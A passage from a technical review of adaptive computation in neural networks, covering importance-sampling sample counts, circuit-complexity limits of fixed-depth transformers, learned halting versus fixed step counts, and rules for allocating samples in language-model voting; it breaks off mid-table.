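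- At 7 nats, fewer than 0.1% survive. A set of 100 samples contains no useful ones 91% of the time.

A fixed count of 100 is therefore about thirteen times the threshold for one query and an eleventh of the threshold for the other. Raising the count to 1,097 for all queries would waste compute on the first and still be too low for a query at 10 nats, which needs about 22,000.

The threshold of exp(D) samples is approximate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that with exp(D + t) samples the expected error shrinks as t grows, and that with exp(D − t) samples even the estimate of a quantity that always equals 1 is likely to be too low. Both results depend on how much the logarithms of the weights vary. When this variation is large, the required number of samples can be several times higher or lower than exp(D).

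The guaranteed error also falls slowly above the threshold. In *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), it is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight. In the simple case above, the error falls at the usual square-root rate, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

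Estimating the chance of a rare event takes even more samples, because the estimate has to be accurate relative to a small probability. Suppose a program uses a perfect sampler and estimates the chance of some harm by counting the samples in which it occurs. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the relevant divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and the program needs about 1,000 samples. A predictor that returns a probability for each sample, rather than a yes or no, can work with fewer samples, but only if those probabilities are reliable.

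Stopping when the average of the samples settles works for votes between two answers, but it can fail for importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the observed variance is an unreliable sign that importance sampling has converged. In the 7-nat example, if all 100 samples are useless, their weights are all zero. The running estimate never changes, so the program would stop immediately with the wrong answer.

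This gives learned allocation an advantage that it lacks in the voting example. A component trained on many queries might recognize, before drawing any samples, the kind of query that needs thousands. However, reducing the divergence from 7 nats to 2 cuts the required number of samples by a factor of about 148, so if a fixed budget is too small, training the sampler to propose better explanations may help more than a better stopping rule.

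### What a constant number of layers cannot compute

The drawbacks discussed so far concern efficiency, but fixed depth may also limit what a network can compute. A plain transformer, the type of network behind most language models, applies the same number of layers to a query of ten tokens as to one of ten thousand. The longer query takes more total computation, but the network does most of it in parallel, and the number of consecutive steps stays the same.

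*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute as their inputs grow. Researchers compare them to circuits of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of NOT, AND, OR and majority gates can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve with the same limit on the growth of its number of steps.

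Transformers with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Researchers prove this by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. Joining a constant number of these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth.

Some simple-sounding problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is working out where five numbered cups end up after a list of rearrangements. The order of the rearrangements matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. A person would track the cups through one rearrangement at a time, but a long enough list has more rearrangements than any fixed number of layers. Another such problem is deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

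These limits are only probable because they depend on unproved assumptions. The cup problem is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. The route problem is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than NL, the class of problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory. Most researchers believe both assumptions, but Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was not even known whether TC⁰ equals P.

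One limit doesn't depend on such an assumption. If each stored value has a constant number of bits, constant-depth transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by similar circuits without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits can't decide whether most of their inputs are 1. The proof shows that they can't do this for inputs of every length, but it doesn't show that a real network fails at the lengths people use.

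### Extra depth, blank tokens and written steps

A small amount of extra depth is enough to solve these problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses looped transformers that repeat a block of layers about log₂ n times on an input of length n. For the cups, the network can combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 instructions. For the map, it can find all pairs of points joined by one street, then by up to two streets, then by up to four, doubling the distance each round.

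For the cup problem, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a network that uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers to handle n instructions, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers it can handle 64 instructions, and with 80 layers it can handle 262,144. Their route-finding network needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. It also needs n³ blank tokens to work in, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

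These networks could exist, but training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers on a version of the cup problem and recorded the longest list each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical figure of four. Widening the layers was a poor substitute for adding more. By their fitted formulas, a list of 100 instructions requires about 16 layers at a width of 512. With only six layers, it would require a width of roughly 840,000, far beyond the widths they tested.

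Widening the computation in other ways doesn't raise this limit either. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that adding blank tokens to the input lets a constant-depth transformer solve every problem in TC⁰, but nothing outside it. The same limit applies to a majority vote over many single-pass answers, because the vote is a majority gate that adds one stage to a circuit whose depth is still constant. Taking more samples can reduce random error, but it can't replace consecutive steps of computation.

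Combining blank tokens with more loops lets the network solve more problems. If the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of log n, the network can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. Some problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, seem to fall outside NC. If NC is smaller than P, as most researchers expect, these problems require many consecutive steps, and a number of loops that grows only as a fixed power of log n will not be enough.

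Written reasoning provides those steps, one forward pass per token. How much it helps depends on the number of tokens:

- About log n written tokens leave a transformer within TC⁰, so on these problems they add less than the same number of loops.
- A number proportional to n is enough for the cup problem, since the model can write down the position of the cups after each instruction. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) establishes this for every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading its input once.
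- If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches similar conclusions for networks with constant precision. Most of these proofs use idealized attention, and the positive results show only that suitable weights exist.

### Budgets that grow with the input

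A budget that grows with input length can remove the ceiling that comes from constant depth, even if the budget isn't learned. In Merrill and Sabharwal's looped networks, the number of loops depends only on the length of the input, so a program can count the n tokens, calculate log₂ n and set the number of loops without any trained component. Some compute would still be wasted, because easy and hard queries of the same length would get the same budget.

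A designer can keep a constant budget by limiting the length of queries, as real systems do anyway. But every query then gets the computation that the longest one might need, which wastes computation on shorter queries. How much this matters depends on the kind of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped network for the cup problem uses 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers, which is 57 for 64 instructions and 153 for 262,144. Running all 153 layers on every query would take less than three times the depth that the shorter list needs. A model that writes one step per instruction would need 4,096 times as many steps for the longer list, and a fixed budget of that size would far exceed what most queries need.

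For any problem in P, some formula based on the query's length gives enough written steps to solve it. The right formula differs between problems, so it is hard to choose one for a general-purpose predictor, whose problems aren't known in advance. The formula also covers the worst case, which may be much harder than a typical query of the same length.

Beyond P, the theory eventually requires a model that decides when to stop. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that their formal definitions set the number of written tokens in advance. The exception is the result that transformers with unlimited written steps can carry out any computation. There, the model has to produce a special token to end the computation, because no formula gives the running time of an arbitrary program. A system with a hard cap cannot carry out every computation, but neither can any other system that has to answer within a limited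 time.

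## Experiments on depth: fixed steps, stopping rules and learned halting

Networks trained to determine their own number of refinement steps usually save a good deal of computation but gain little accuracy over a well-chosen fixed number. The apparent benefit depends heavily on which fixed-step network is used for comparison. Hand-written stopping rules have matched learned halting in some experiments and done clearly worse in others.

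### How a halting unit learns to stop

A halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each refinement step. Training it is awkward because stopping is a yes-or-no choice, but neural networks learn through small adjustments to continuous quantities. Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016) gets around this by adding up the halting numbers until the total passes 0.99, then outputting a weighted average of the answers from every step taken.

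Suppose the halting numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the network stops there. The first two answers get weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and the third gets the remaining 0.3. The ponder cost is the number of steps plus this remainder, or 3.3. Training can't adjust the number of steps smoothly, but it can shrink the remainder by raising the earlier halting numbers until the network stops a step sooner.

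PonderNet, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell introduced in 2021, treats the halting number as a probability. If h_d is the chance of stopping at step d once the network has got that far, the chance that it stops at exactly that step is

q(d) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_{d−1}) × h_d

With a hard cap, the last step takes whatever probability is left. *Learning When to Think* gives an example with a cap of four steps, where the chances of stopping on reaching each of the first three are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25. The overall chances of stopping at the four steps are then 0.20, 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6), 0.08 and 0.24, for an average of 2.36 steps. PonderNet's training loss averages the prediction error over this distribution. It also penalises the network for departing from a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping on reaching a step is always the same, rather than penalising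 each step taken.

Both methods train the halting unit through prediction error, so they don't need reinforcement learning. Salla and Stepputtis use reinforcement learning because most of their networks control simulated robots. They treat the stopping step and the action as one decision. If the result is better than expected, training makes that stopping step and action more likely. A penalty on the expected number of steps discourages long runs.

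They also trained a halting unit without any reward. This unit only predicts whether the next step would leave the output almost unchanged, and its training can't alter the rest of the network. On most of the seven tasks used to compare halting methods, it scored about as well as the reward-trained unit. It averaged 4.20 steps across all twelve tasks in the study, about a quarter more than the reward-trained unit's 3.32, but its training didn't penalize extra steps. A Predictor could use a separate halting loss of this kind.

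### Twelve tasks with a cap of eight steps

The main experiment compared learned halting with networks that always took 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, using five training runs per setting. Eleven of the twelve tasks involve control, such as steering a robot arm or navigating a maze. The twelfth, RTE, involves predicting whether one piece of text follows from another.

Salla and Stepputtis also built a reference that runs the same trained network but sets the number of steps from difficulty estimates unavailable to the halting unit, such as whether the robot's gripper is touching an object. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between learned halting and the best fixed network. Scores are comparable only within a row.

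| Task | Best fixed score (steps) | Learned halting (average steps) | Difference | Privileged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, main version | 0.5095 (4) | 0.5209 (3.15) | +0.0114* | 0.7367 |
| Scene | 0.4075 (8) | 0.4167 (5.05) | +0.0092* | 0.5565 |
| StackCube | 0.4508 (4) | 0.4579 (3.77) | +0.0071 | 0.6274 |
| RTE (text) | 0.8311 (8) | 0.8334 (3.07) | +0.0023 | 0.9323 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.9329 (8) | 0.9348 (3.04) | +0.0019* | 0.9744 |
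| Double cube | 0.4281 (8) | 0.4299 (5.19) | +0.0018 | 0.5646 |
| PickCube | 0.4911 (4) | 0.4926 (3.47) | +0.0015 | 0.6756 |
| DistShift | 1.0000 (1) | 1.0000 (1.00) | 0 | 1.0000 |
| Puzzle | 0.4069 (8) | 0.4022 (5.60) | −0.0047 | 0.5185 |
| AntMaze, uniform version | 0.6916 (1) | 0.6776 (2.24) | −0.0140* | 0.8685 |
| FourRooms | 0.9730 (8) | 0.9514 (2.43) | −0.0216* | 0.9730 |
| RareEvent | 0.6338 (1) | 0.5918 (1.86) | −0.0420* | 0.7523 |

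Learned halting led on seven tasks, tied on one and trailed on four. Three of the leads and three of the deficits were significant. The largest lead was about 0.011 and the largest deficit 0.042. Its clearer benefit was reduced computation. On HalfCheetah, Scene, double cube and RTE, the best fixed network used eight steps, while learned halting scored slightly higher with an average of three to five. On four of the control tasks, each decision took 31–44% less time than with eight steps. Training took longer than for the eight-step network, by 22% on PickCube.

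The halting unit took too many steps on some tasks and too few on another. In the uniform version of AntMaze and in RareEvent, a stacking task with occasional slips, one step was best, but the unit took about two and scored lower. In FourRooms, a grid the agent has to cross, the unit stopped after 2.43 steps on average, although the eight-step network did better. A version trained with Graves's method took 6.82 steps there and scored higher than the reward-trained unit.

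The privileged reference suggests that much better allocation is possible. In a separate evaluation on eight tasks, learned halting closed only 5.4% of the gap between the fixed network and the reference. The main difficulty seems to be predicting which decisions will benefit from more steps. On four tasks, a probe given the true benefit of later steps closed 29.8% of the gap, compared with 6.1% for the default unit. No deployed system could have that information, so the gap overstates what better training could achieve.

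### What the ablations credit to stopping

The networks with learned halting were also trained to predict the eventual reward after every refinement step. This extra supervision could improve their internal state whether or not they ever stopped early. To separate the two effects, Salla and Stepputtis trained networks on six tasks, turning learned stopping and the extra supervision on or off independently.

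| | Neither | Supervision only | Stopping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.421 | 0.434 | 0.472 | 0.488 |
| AntMaze | 0.451 | 0.458 | 0.505 | 0.518 |
| RareEvent | 0.558 | 0.589 | 0.560 | 0.591 |

Stopping appears to matter more on PickCube and AntMaze, while supervision accounts for nearly all the gain on RareEvent. The apparent effect of stopping includes the effect of extra computation, because the networks without learned stopping took only one step and the others averaged between 1.8 and 3.9. A separately trained network that always took four steps scored 0.491 on PickCube, slightly above the complete method in this test, and 0.510 on AntMaze, slightly below it.

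The halting unit did allocate its steps sensibly. The network averaged 1.8 steps while the robot arm in PickCube was approaching the cube, a phase that made up 56% of its decisions. It averaged 5.7 while the arm was grasping the cube and 6.2 while the arm was steadying it or recovering from a slip. Forcing two more steps raised later reward about ten times as much during steadying and recovery as during the approach.

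### The one prediction task

RTE is the closest of the twelve tests to what a predictor does, but its result is weak evidence about accuracy. It has only 277 questions, so the lead of 0.0023 over the eight-step network amounts to less than one question.

A frozen language model, GPT-2, processed the text once, and only a small block after it repeated. In a timing test, learned halting cut the number of refinement steps by 49% but the total time by only 7.8%, from 9.41 to 8.68 milliseconds, because GPT-2 accounted for most of the computation. A large predictor would save a similarly small share of its running time if only a small final block looped, and much more if most of its layers did.

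### Sudoku and the 11-fold saving

Learned halting saves far more compute when difficulty varies widely. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a looped network with five million parameters on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Each step is equivalent to 42 layers. The halting unit learns from the training solutions to predict whether the current grid is correct. They ran the same model with and without halting on a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles.

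| Maximum steps | Accuracy, always running the maximum | Accuracy with learned halting | Average steps with halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 5.4 |
| 64 | 90.9% | 90.1% | 10.9 |
| 256 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 23.8 |
| 1,024 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 58.7 |

At the largest cap, halting cut the average number of steps by a factor of 17 but raised the share of failed puzzles by about a fifth, from 3.9% to 4.7%. Comparing rows shows the effect of allocation more fairly. The halting network solved 93.7% of puzzles with an average of 23.8 steps, while a fixed 64 steps solved 90.9% with more than twice the computation. Easy puzzles settle within about five steps and a few need hundreds, which is the situation where the allocation theorem predicts the most waste from a fixed budget.

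The paper's headline figure, an 11.34-fold reduction in computation, combines the effects of learned halting and changes to training. It compares the new model, with halting, against an older kind of looped network when both solve 92.99% of the sampled puzzles. During training, Huang and colleagues started the new model from random internal states and added noise to its steps. These changes alone reduced computation 3.76-fold, which leaves a factor of about three for learned halting.

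Halting also helped during training. Solved puzzles left the batch early, so the network spent more of its computation on the ones it still got wrong, which raised test accuracy from 75.4% to 84.8%. When the researchers instead removed each puzzle as soon as its answer matched the known solution, accuracy fell to 13.6% and the network drifted towards taking a single step.

A designer could keep the training benefit of learned halting and still deploy a fixed budget. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), an earlier puzzle-solving network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, does this by training with a halting unit and ignoring it at run time.

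### Stopping when the internal state settles

A written rule can also stop a looped network once further steps barely change its state. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) stops the network when every component of the state changes by less than a tenth of the largest component. If the state circles around a solution without reaching it, another written rule shrinks the steps. An operator can trade accuracy for speed by changing how quickly the steps shrink.

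The researchers tested this rule on two versions of the cup problem, training on lists of 32 rearrangements and testing on lists of 128. On the version limited to certain rearrangements, their network was right 98.1% of the time. A version of TRM modified for the task scored 91.4% when it ran all its steps and 65.3% when its learned halting unit chose when to stop. On the version with all rearrangements, learned halting reached 96.2%, but the model learned to vary the number of steps in only a few of the training runs and always used the maximum in the others.

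These results show that learned halting can fail badly on inputs longer than those it trained on. They don't show that the written rule caused the higher score, because Movahedi and colleagues also changed how the layers pass information from one step to the next. Their network solved 94.2% of puzzles on the full Sudoku test. Equilibrium Reasoners solved 93.0% of the same test by always running 64 steps, and 95.3% of the smaller sample with learned halting and a cap of 1,024 steps. These results show no advantage for the written rule over learned halting. Movahedi and colleagues also kept finished puzzles in the batch until the last one was done, so stopping early reduced the step counts but not the actual computation. Huang and colleagues replaced finished puzzles immediately and did save computation.

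A state that has stopped changing may still hold a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found that the older looped networks sometimes settled on incorrect grids. After they changed the training, settling became a much better sign that the answer was correct. So although a convergence rule has no learned component, its reliability depends on how the network was trained.

*Thinking in Latents* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its system, AdaAnchor, places a few trained vectors before a mathematics question, and the model rewrites them on each pass. The model stops once the vectors' average has barely changed direction for several passes in a row. Across two models and three sets of questions, the model averaged 3.1 to 4.1 passes, under a cap of eight. Stopping early matched or beat always running eight passes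 in all six cases, by up to 4.7 percentage points.

Since accuracy mostly rose as computation fell, eight passes may have been too many. A network fixed at three or four passes might have done as well, but the main results don't include one, so they can't show that adapting the number of passes to each question helped.

### Choosing the number of steps before starting

More steps can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Dynamic K-Head*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model that normally makes six silent updates to its internal state before answering, using every number of updates from 0 to 12. With six updates, the model solved 690 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Of the 629 it missed, it solved 138 with at least one smaller number of updates and 30 with at least one larger number, with 13 problems in both counts. In all, it solved 845 problems with at least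 one setting, although some of those successes were probably luck because it had thirteen attempts at each problem.

A halting unit can stop or continue, but it can't return to an earlier, better state. Li and colleagues therefore add a single layer that reads the question and chooses 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 updates before the first one runs. Another language model rates each training question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and training encourages similar choices for questions with similar ratings. Training doesn't specify the best number of updates for any question or require harder questions to get more.

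Accuracy rose from 52.31% to 54.44%, or about 28 more problems solved. The average token count fell from 15.21 to 12.03, including both silent updates and written text. Counting the text matters because a model that makes fewer silent updates may write more. In one example, the model made a single update and then wrote 28 tokens. With a second version of the training data, which had the reasoning in ordinary sentences, accuracy rose by 3.6 points, but the token count also rose by about two.

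The two models differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they use a fixed number of updates. The fixed model trained only with six updates, while the adaptive one trained with varying numbers, which may have made it better at answering after different numbers of updates. A fixed model trained with the same varying numbers of updates would be a stronger baseline.

### Written and learned rules on the same network

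Salla and Stepputtis made the most direct comparison by replacing only the halting unit in their trained network. The table shows scores for three tasks, with average steps in brackets.

| Stopping rule | RTE | AntMaze | StackCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned halting | 0.833 (3.07) | 0.521 (3.15) | 0.458 (3.77) |
| Stop when two successive outputs agree | 0.811 (3.04) | 0.497 (2.85) | 0.438 (3.42) |
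| Stop when predicted reward stops rising | 0.796 (2.93) | 0.468 (3.14) | 0.407 (3.86) |
| Stop when the output is confident | 0.762 (3.23) | 0.463 (3.07) | 0.422 (3.86) |

With similar amounts of computation, learned halting beat every hand-written stopping rule. The best of these rules, stopping when successive outputs agree, came within about two to two and a half points of learned halting.

The test favours the learned unit, though, because the network was trained alongside it. Each step has its own output layer, which learned mainly from cases where the unit stopped at that step. On RareEvent, for example, two of the written rules always stopped at step two, the earliest they can stop because they need a previous step for comparison. They scored 0.420, while a network trained to take two steps scored 0.574.

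The written rules ran on a network trained with a different rule, but that mismatch can't fully explain their results. The privileged reference also replaced the halting unit, and it scored far higher than the unit on most tasks. The written rules also seem to have been worse at identifying which decisions needed more steps.

Written rules do better when the network is trained for them. POGP, an earlier method for robot control, trains the network to predict the value of each further step, and a rule stops it when the predicted gain becomes small. On four simulated walking and running tasks, POGP earned about the same reward as learned halting but used more steps, for example 5.8 against 4.2 on HalfCheetah. On Ouro, too, a written threshold came within one or two points of the trained exit gate. Replacing learned halting with a suitable written rule might therefore lower a predictor's accuracy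 by a point or two, or add some steps, but none of these tests used a large model trained to estimate probabilities.

### How a weak fixed baseline flatters adaptive methods

A network that stops early looks efficient compared with one that takes too many steps. On PickCube, Salla and Stepputtis first compared learned halting with the best fixed network from a group tuned for a cap of eight steps, and learned halting led by 0.0185. The lead fell to 0.0015 against a better fixed network from a group tuned for a cap of four. Across all twelve tasks, using the best fixed network from any group reduced learned halting's significant wins from seven to three.

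The baseline also affects the comparison with the privileged reference. The paper reports that learned halting closed 9.2% of the gap on PickCube, measured from the weaker eight-step network. The figure falls to 0.8% when the better four-step network is the baseline.

Only a comparison at equal compute can show whether choosing where to use the steps helps, and the benchmark allows a rough comparison of this kind. On five tasks, including RTE, learned halting averaged between three and four steps. It beat the fixed four-step network on all five, by 0.0015 to 0.0114, while using slightly less computation. This is better evidence for learned allocation than a comparison with eight steps, but it suggests a small gain.

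The study's separate test at equal average depth covered only FourRooms and Puzzle, two tasks where learned halting had trailed. Learned halting moved ahead on Puzzle by 0.6 to 0.9 points when training put more weight on the extra supervision. On FourRooms, it stayed behind by 0.7 to 2.1 points at all twenty settings tried. The FourRooms result is hard to reconcile with the main benchmark, where learned halting scored 0.951 and fixed networks with two and four steps scored 0.822 and 0.919. The two tests used separate training runs, which may explain the conflict, but the FourRooms result still deserves less confidence than agreement across twenty settings would normally justify.

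Matching computation also changes the result of a test of the halting unit's choices. The researchers forced the network to stop after one step on the decisions where it normally took the most. This lowered the score by an average of 0.089 over nine tasks, compared with 0.043 when they cut short the same number of random decisions. But cutting the long decisions removed more steps, and when the random cuts removed the same total number of steps, the score fell by 0.078. About three quarters of the difference between the first two drops therefore came from removing more computation. The rest suggests that the unit places its steps somewhat better than chance.

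### Whether extra depth is worth paying for

Allocating extra steps can only help if those steps are useful. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) tested this by adding a loop to existing Qwen language models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The loop ran about a quarter of the layers a second time for every token, so each token took roughly 1.25 times the computation. The paper compared each looped model with an identically trained model without the loop, then with the best way to use the same computation without a loop, such as allowing longer answers.

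Only the smallest model passed both tests. It averaged 48.3% on two mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2% for its twin. After the same short training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.3% with the loop and 82.7% without it, and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% and 86.5%. Neither difference was significant. On harder benchmarks, a loop changed the 4-billion-parameter model's score by less than a point, even though the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher, so easy questions don't explain the lack of improvement.

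Even the smallest model's gain from looping would have disappeared against a different baseline. Small models often run out of tokens while reasoning and never give an answer. A written rule that makes the model answer shortly before the limit raised the unlooped model from 44% to 54%, well above the looped model without the rule. When both models used the rule, the looped model still led at equal computation, by 57.3% to 54.8%. If only the looped model had used the rule, a researcher would have credited the loop with an improvement that came mostly from the rule.

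These loops had little training, at most about five billion tokens. Sukthanker and Cameron note that looped models benefit from extra steps when they learn to use them during pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. They also cite a study of a method called TaH2, in which looping for every token did worse at equal computation but looping for only some tokens helped. So even when a fixed loop doesn't improve results enough to justify its computation, some of its steps may still be worth taking on some inputs.

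## Experiments on sample counts and reasoning length in language models

Written rules can halve the number of answers a program samples from a language model, with almost no loss of accuracy, when most of the questions are easy for the model. They save much less on hard questions. Rules that cut written reasoning short also save some computation, though a fixed limit on its length can do nearly as well. Trained controllers have rarely beaten written rules in direct comparisons, mainly because it is hard to predict which questions more computation will help.

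### Voting until the result is settled

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over a fixed number of worked answers, under the name self-consistency.

Early-stopping self-consistency, which Yiwei Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, stops once the last few answers all agree. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method by Pranjal Aggarwal, Aman Madaan and colleagues, estimates the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead if sampling went on forever. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, the rule considers only the top two answers and initially treats every possible split between them as equally likely. With a threshold of 95%, it stops at these points:

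- If every answer agrees, it stops after four, when the probability is 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 96.9%.
- If one answer differs, it needs a vote of six to one (96.5%).
- If two answers agree on an alternative, it needs eight to two (96.7%).

The rule is a Bayesian relative of Wald's sequential test, and no part of it is learned.

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules with a fixed vote of 16 answers on five models. The table shows accuracy for the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, and the figures in brackets show the computation saved relative to the fixed vote.

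| Benchmark | One answer | 16 answers | Last four agree | Adaptive-Consistency | Confidence-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% (71%) | 97.0% (71%) | 97.0% (79%) |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 77.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% (57%) | 83.8% (58%) | 83.6% (65%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 37.5% | 42.9% | 42.8% (30%) | 43.0% (34%) | 42.5% (40%) |
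| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 35.5% | 45.7% | 45.7% (43%) | 45.7% (46%) | 47.2% (56%) |

The last column shows Kim and colleagues' own rule. It accepts a single answer if the model's token probabilities are high enough, and otherwise gives confident answers more weight in the vote. Its thresholds come from data, but it uses no trained network.

Across all five models, Adaptive-Consistency never scored more than 0.3 points below the fixed vote. It saved 49–71% of the computation on GSM8K but only 7–34% on Omni-MATH, where the answers disagreed more, and it saved the least with the weakest model. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule will save as much on a new kind of question as it did in testing.

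These figures probably overstate the benefit of adapting to each question, because the comparison doesn't include a smaller fixed vote. On GSM8K, a single answer from Gemma-3-27B scored within 1.4 points of the 16-answer vote with a sixteenth of the computation. A fixed vote of five answers would use about as much computation as Adaptive-Consistency did there, and might have scored nearly as well.

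In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), extra samples mostly changed the answers to questions with close votes. After 16 runs on each of about a thousand questions, 457 questions had unanimous answers and 90 had a winning margin of two votes or fewer. The researchers then drew 16 more samples for each of the 201 questions with margins of up to six. This changed 33 answers, 29 of them among the 90 closest votes. A written rule can find these close questions by counting votes. The full system then raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.3%, but it drew up to 512 samples for some questions, so the rise doesn't show a gain at equal computation.

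### Agreement on a wrong answer

The GPQA results show that votes often settle quickly on a wrong answer. Adaptive-Consistency always draws at least four of the 16 answers, so it can save at most 75% of the computation on any question. Gemma-3-27B got 45.7% of the questions right, so stopping early on those could save at most 34% of the total computation. Adaptive-Consistency saved 46%. If the answers were of similar length, it must have stopped early on a wrong answer for at least 15% of all questions.

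The full vote has the same weakness, so stopping early didn't cause these errors. But a scaffold that treats early agreement as a sign of reliability would count these wrong answers as reliable. Checking with a different method may help. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* compares answers the model reasons out in words with answers from programs it writes, and treats agreement between the two as strong evidence that the answer is correct. This check still fails if the model misreads the question the same way both times.

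Voting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on mathematics. They compared a vote over five random samples with the single answer each model gave when it always picked the most likely token. Depending on the model and the test, voting changed 4–12.5% of answers from wrong to right and 3–10.5% from right to wrong. In the worst case, with a compressed version of the smaller model, voting lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%.

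In 80–90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The right answer was among the samples in 42–67% of these cases but lost the vote. Keeping the single answer unless the vote was clear could prevent some of these errors and would require only the vote counts. Yang and colleagues drew one set of samples per model and test, so chance probably explains some of the reversals.

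### Assigning samples in advance

A program can also decide how many samples a question gets before drawing any. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small predictor to estimate from the question alone how much each further sample would help. Given a batch of questions and a total budget, their program assigns each sample to the question with the largest predicted gain. They compared this with a fixed allocation that spreads the same total computation evenly across the questions.

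On mathematics, the trained predictor matched the fixed method with 25–50% fewer samples when the budget averaged eight or more samples per question, but it gained little with smaller budgets. On programming problems, it did clearly better with budgets below eight samples, but did worse than the even split with larger budgets.

Small prediction errors explain the failure. The model failed every attempt at half of the programming problems. Suppose the predictor gives one of these a 1% chance of success per attempt. After 20 attempts, the predicted gain from one more is 0.01 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.8 percentage points. For a problem with a true 30% chance, the gain is only 0.02 points, because 20 attempts have almost certainly solved it already. The program therefore keeps allocating samples to the problem the model never solves. A cruder version, which sorted problems into groups and gave each group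 a fixed number of samples, beat the even split at every budget.

Both experiments counted a question as solved if any sample was correct, using unit tests to check programs and known answers to check mathematics. A hand-written rule could stop sampling at the first program that passes the unit tests, but Damani and colleagues didn't compare their predictor with this rule. The even split kept drawing samples after a success, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving needed a trained predictor.

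*Give Up to Get More* (2026) proves that when a program assigns attempts in advance, questions of intermediate difficulty should get the most. By the same arithmetic, a tenth attempt raises the chance of solving a question by 0.9 percentage points if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 3.9 points if the chance is 10%, and 0.1 points if it is 50%. When the budget is tight, the best plan gives the hardest questions no attempts.

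Written rules can approximate such a plan. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) draws a few samples for every question, estimates difficulty from their disagreement, and uses the same formula to divide the rest of a fixed total among the questions. *Make Every Penny Count* (2024) estimates how many samples a question needs from the number that similar questions needed.

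Trained classifiers seem most useful when the budget is tight but not extremely small. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), allocating tokens with a trained difficulty classifier improved most over an even split at budgets of 80–160 tokens per problem. Broad difficulty classes often worked as well as or better than finer predictions.

### A controller made of prompts

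In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) let a language model configure its own search. For each mathematics problem, they prompt the model to write a plan, choose tools such as a numerical check, and choose a search method and its width. They did not train the model to make these choices, and the prompts contain many rules. But a trained model interprets those rules, so the allocation is still learned in a loose sense.

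The full system repeats this process ten times for every problem, so only the work within each run adapts. A separate verifier with seven billion parameters, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, scores each step from 0 to 1. These scores guide the search within a run, and the program returns the answer from the run with the highest average score. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
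|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 43.8% | 71.2% |
| Ten direct answers, verifier chooses | 44.6% | 72.0% |
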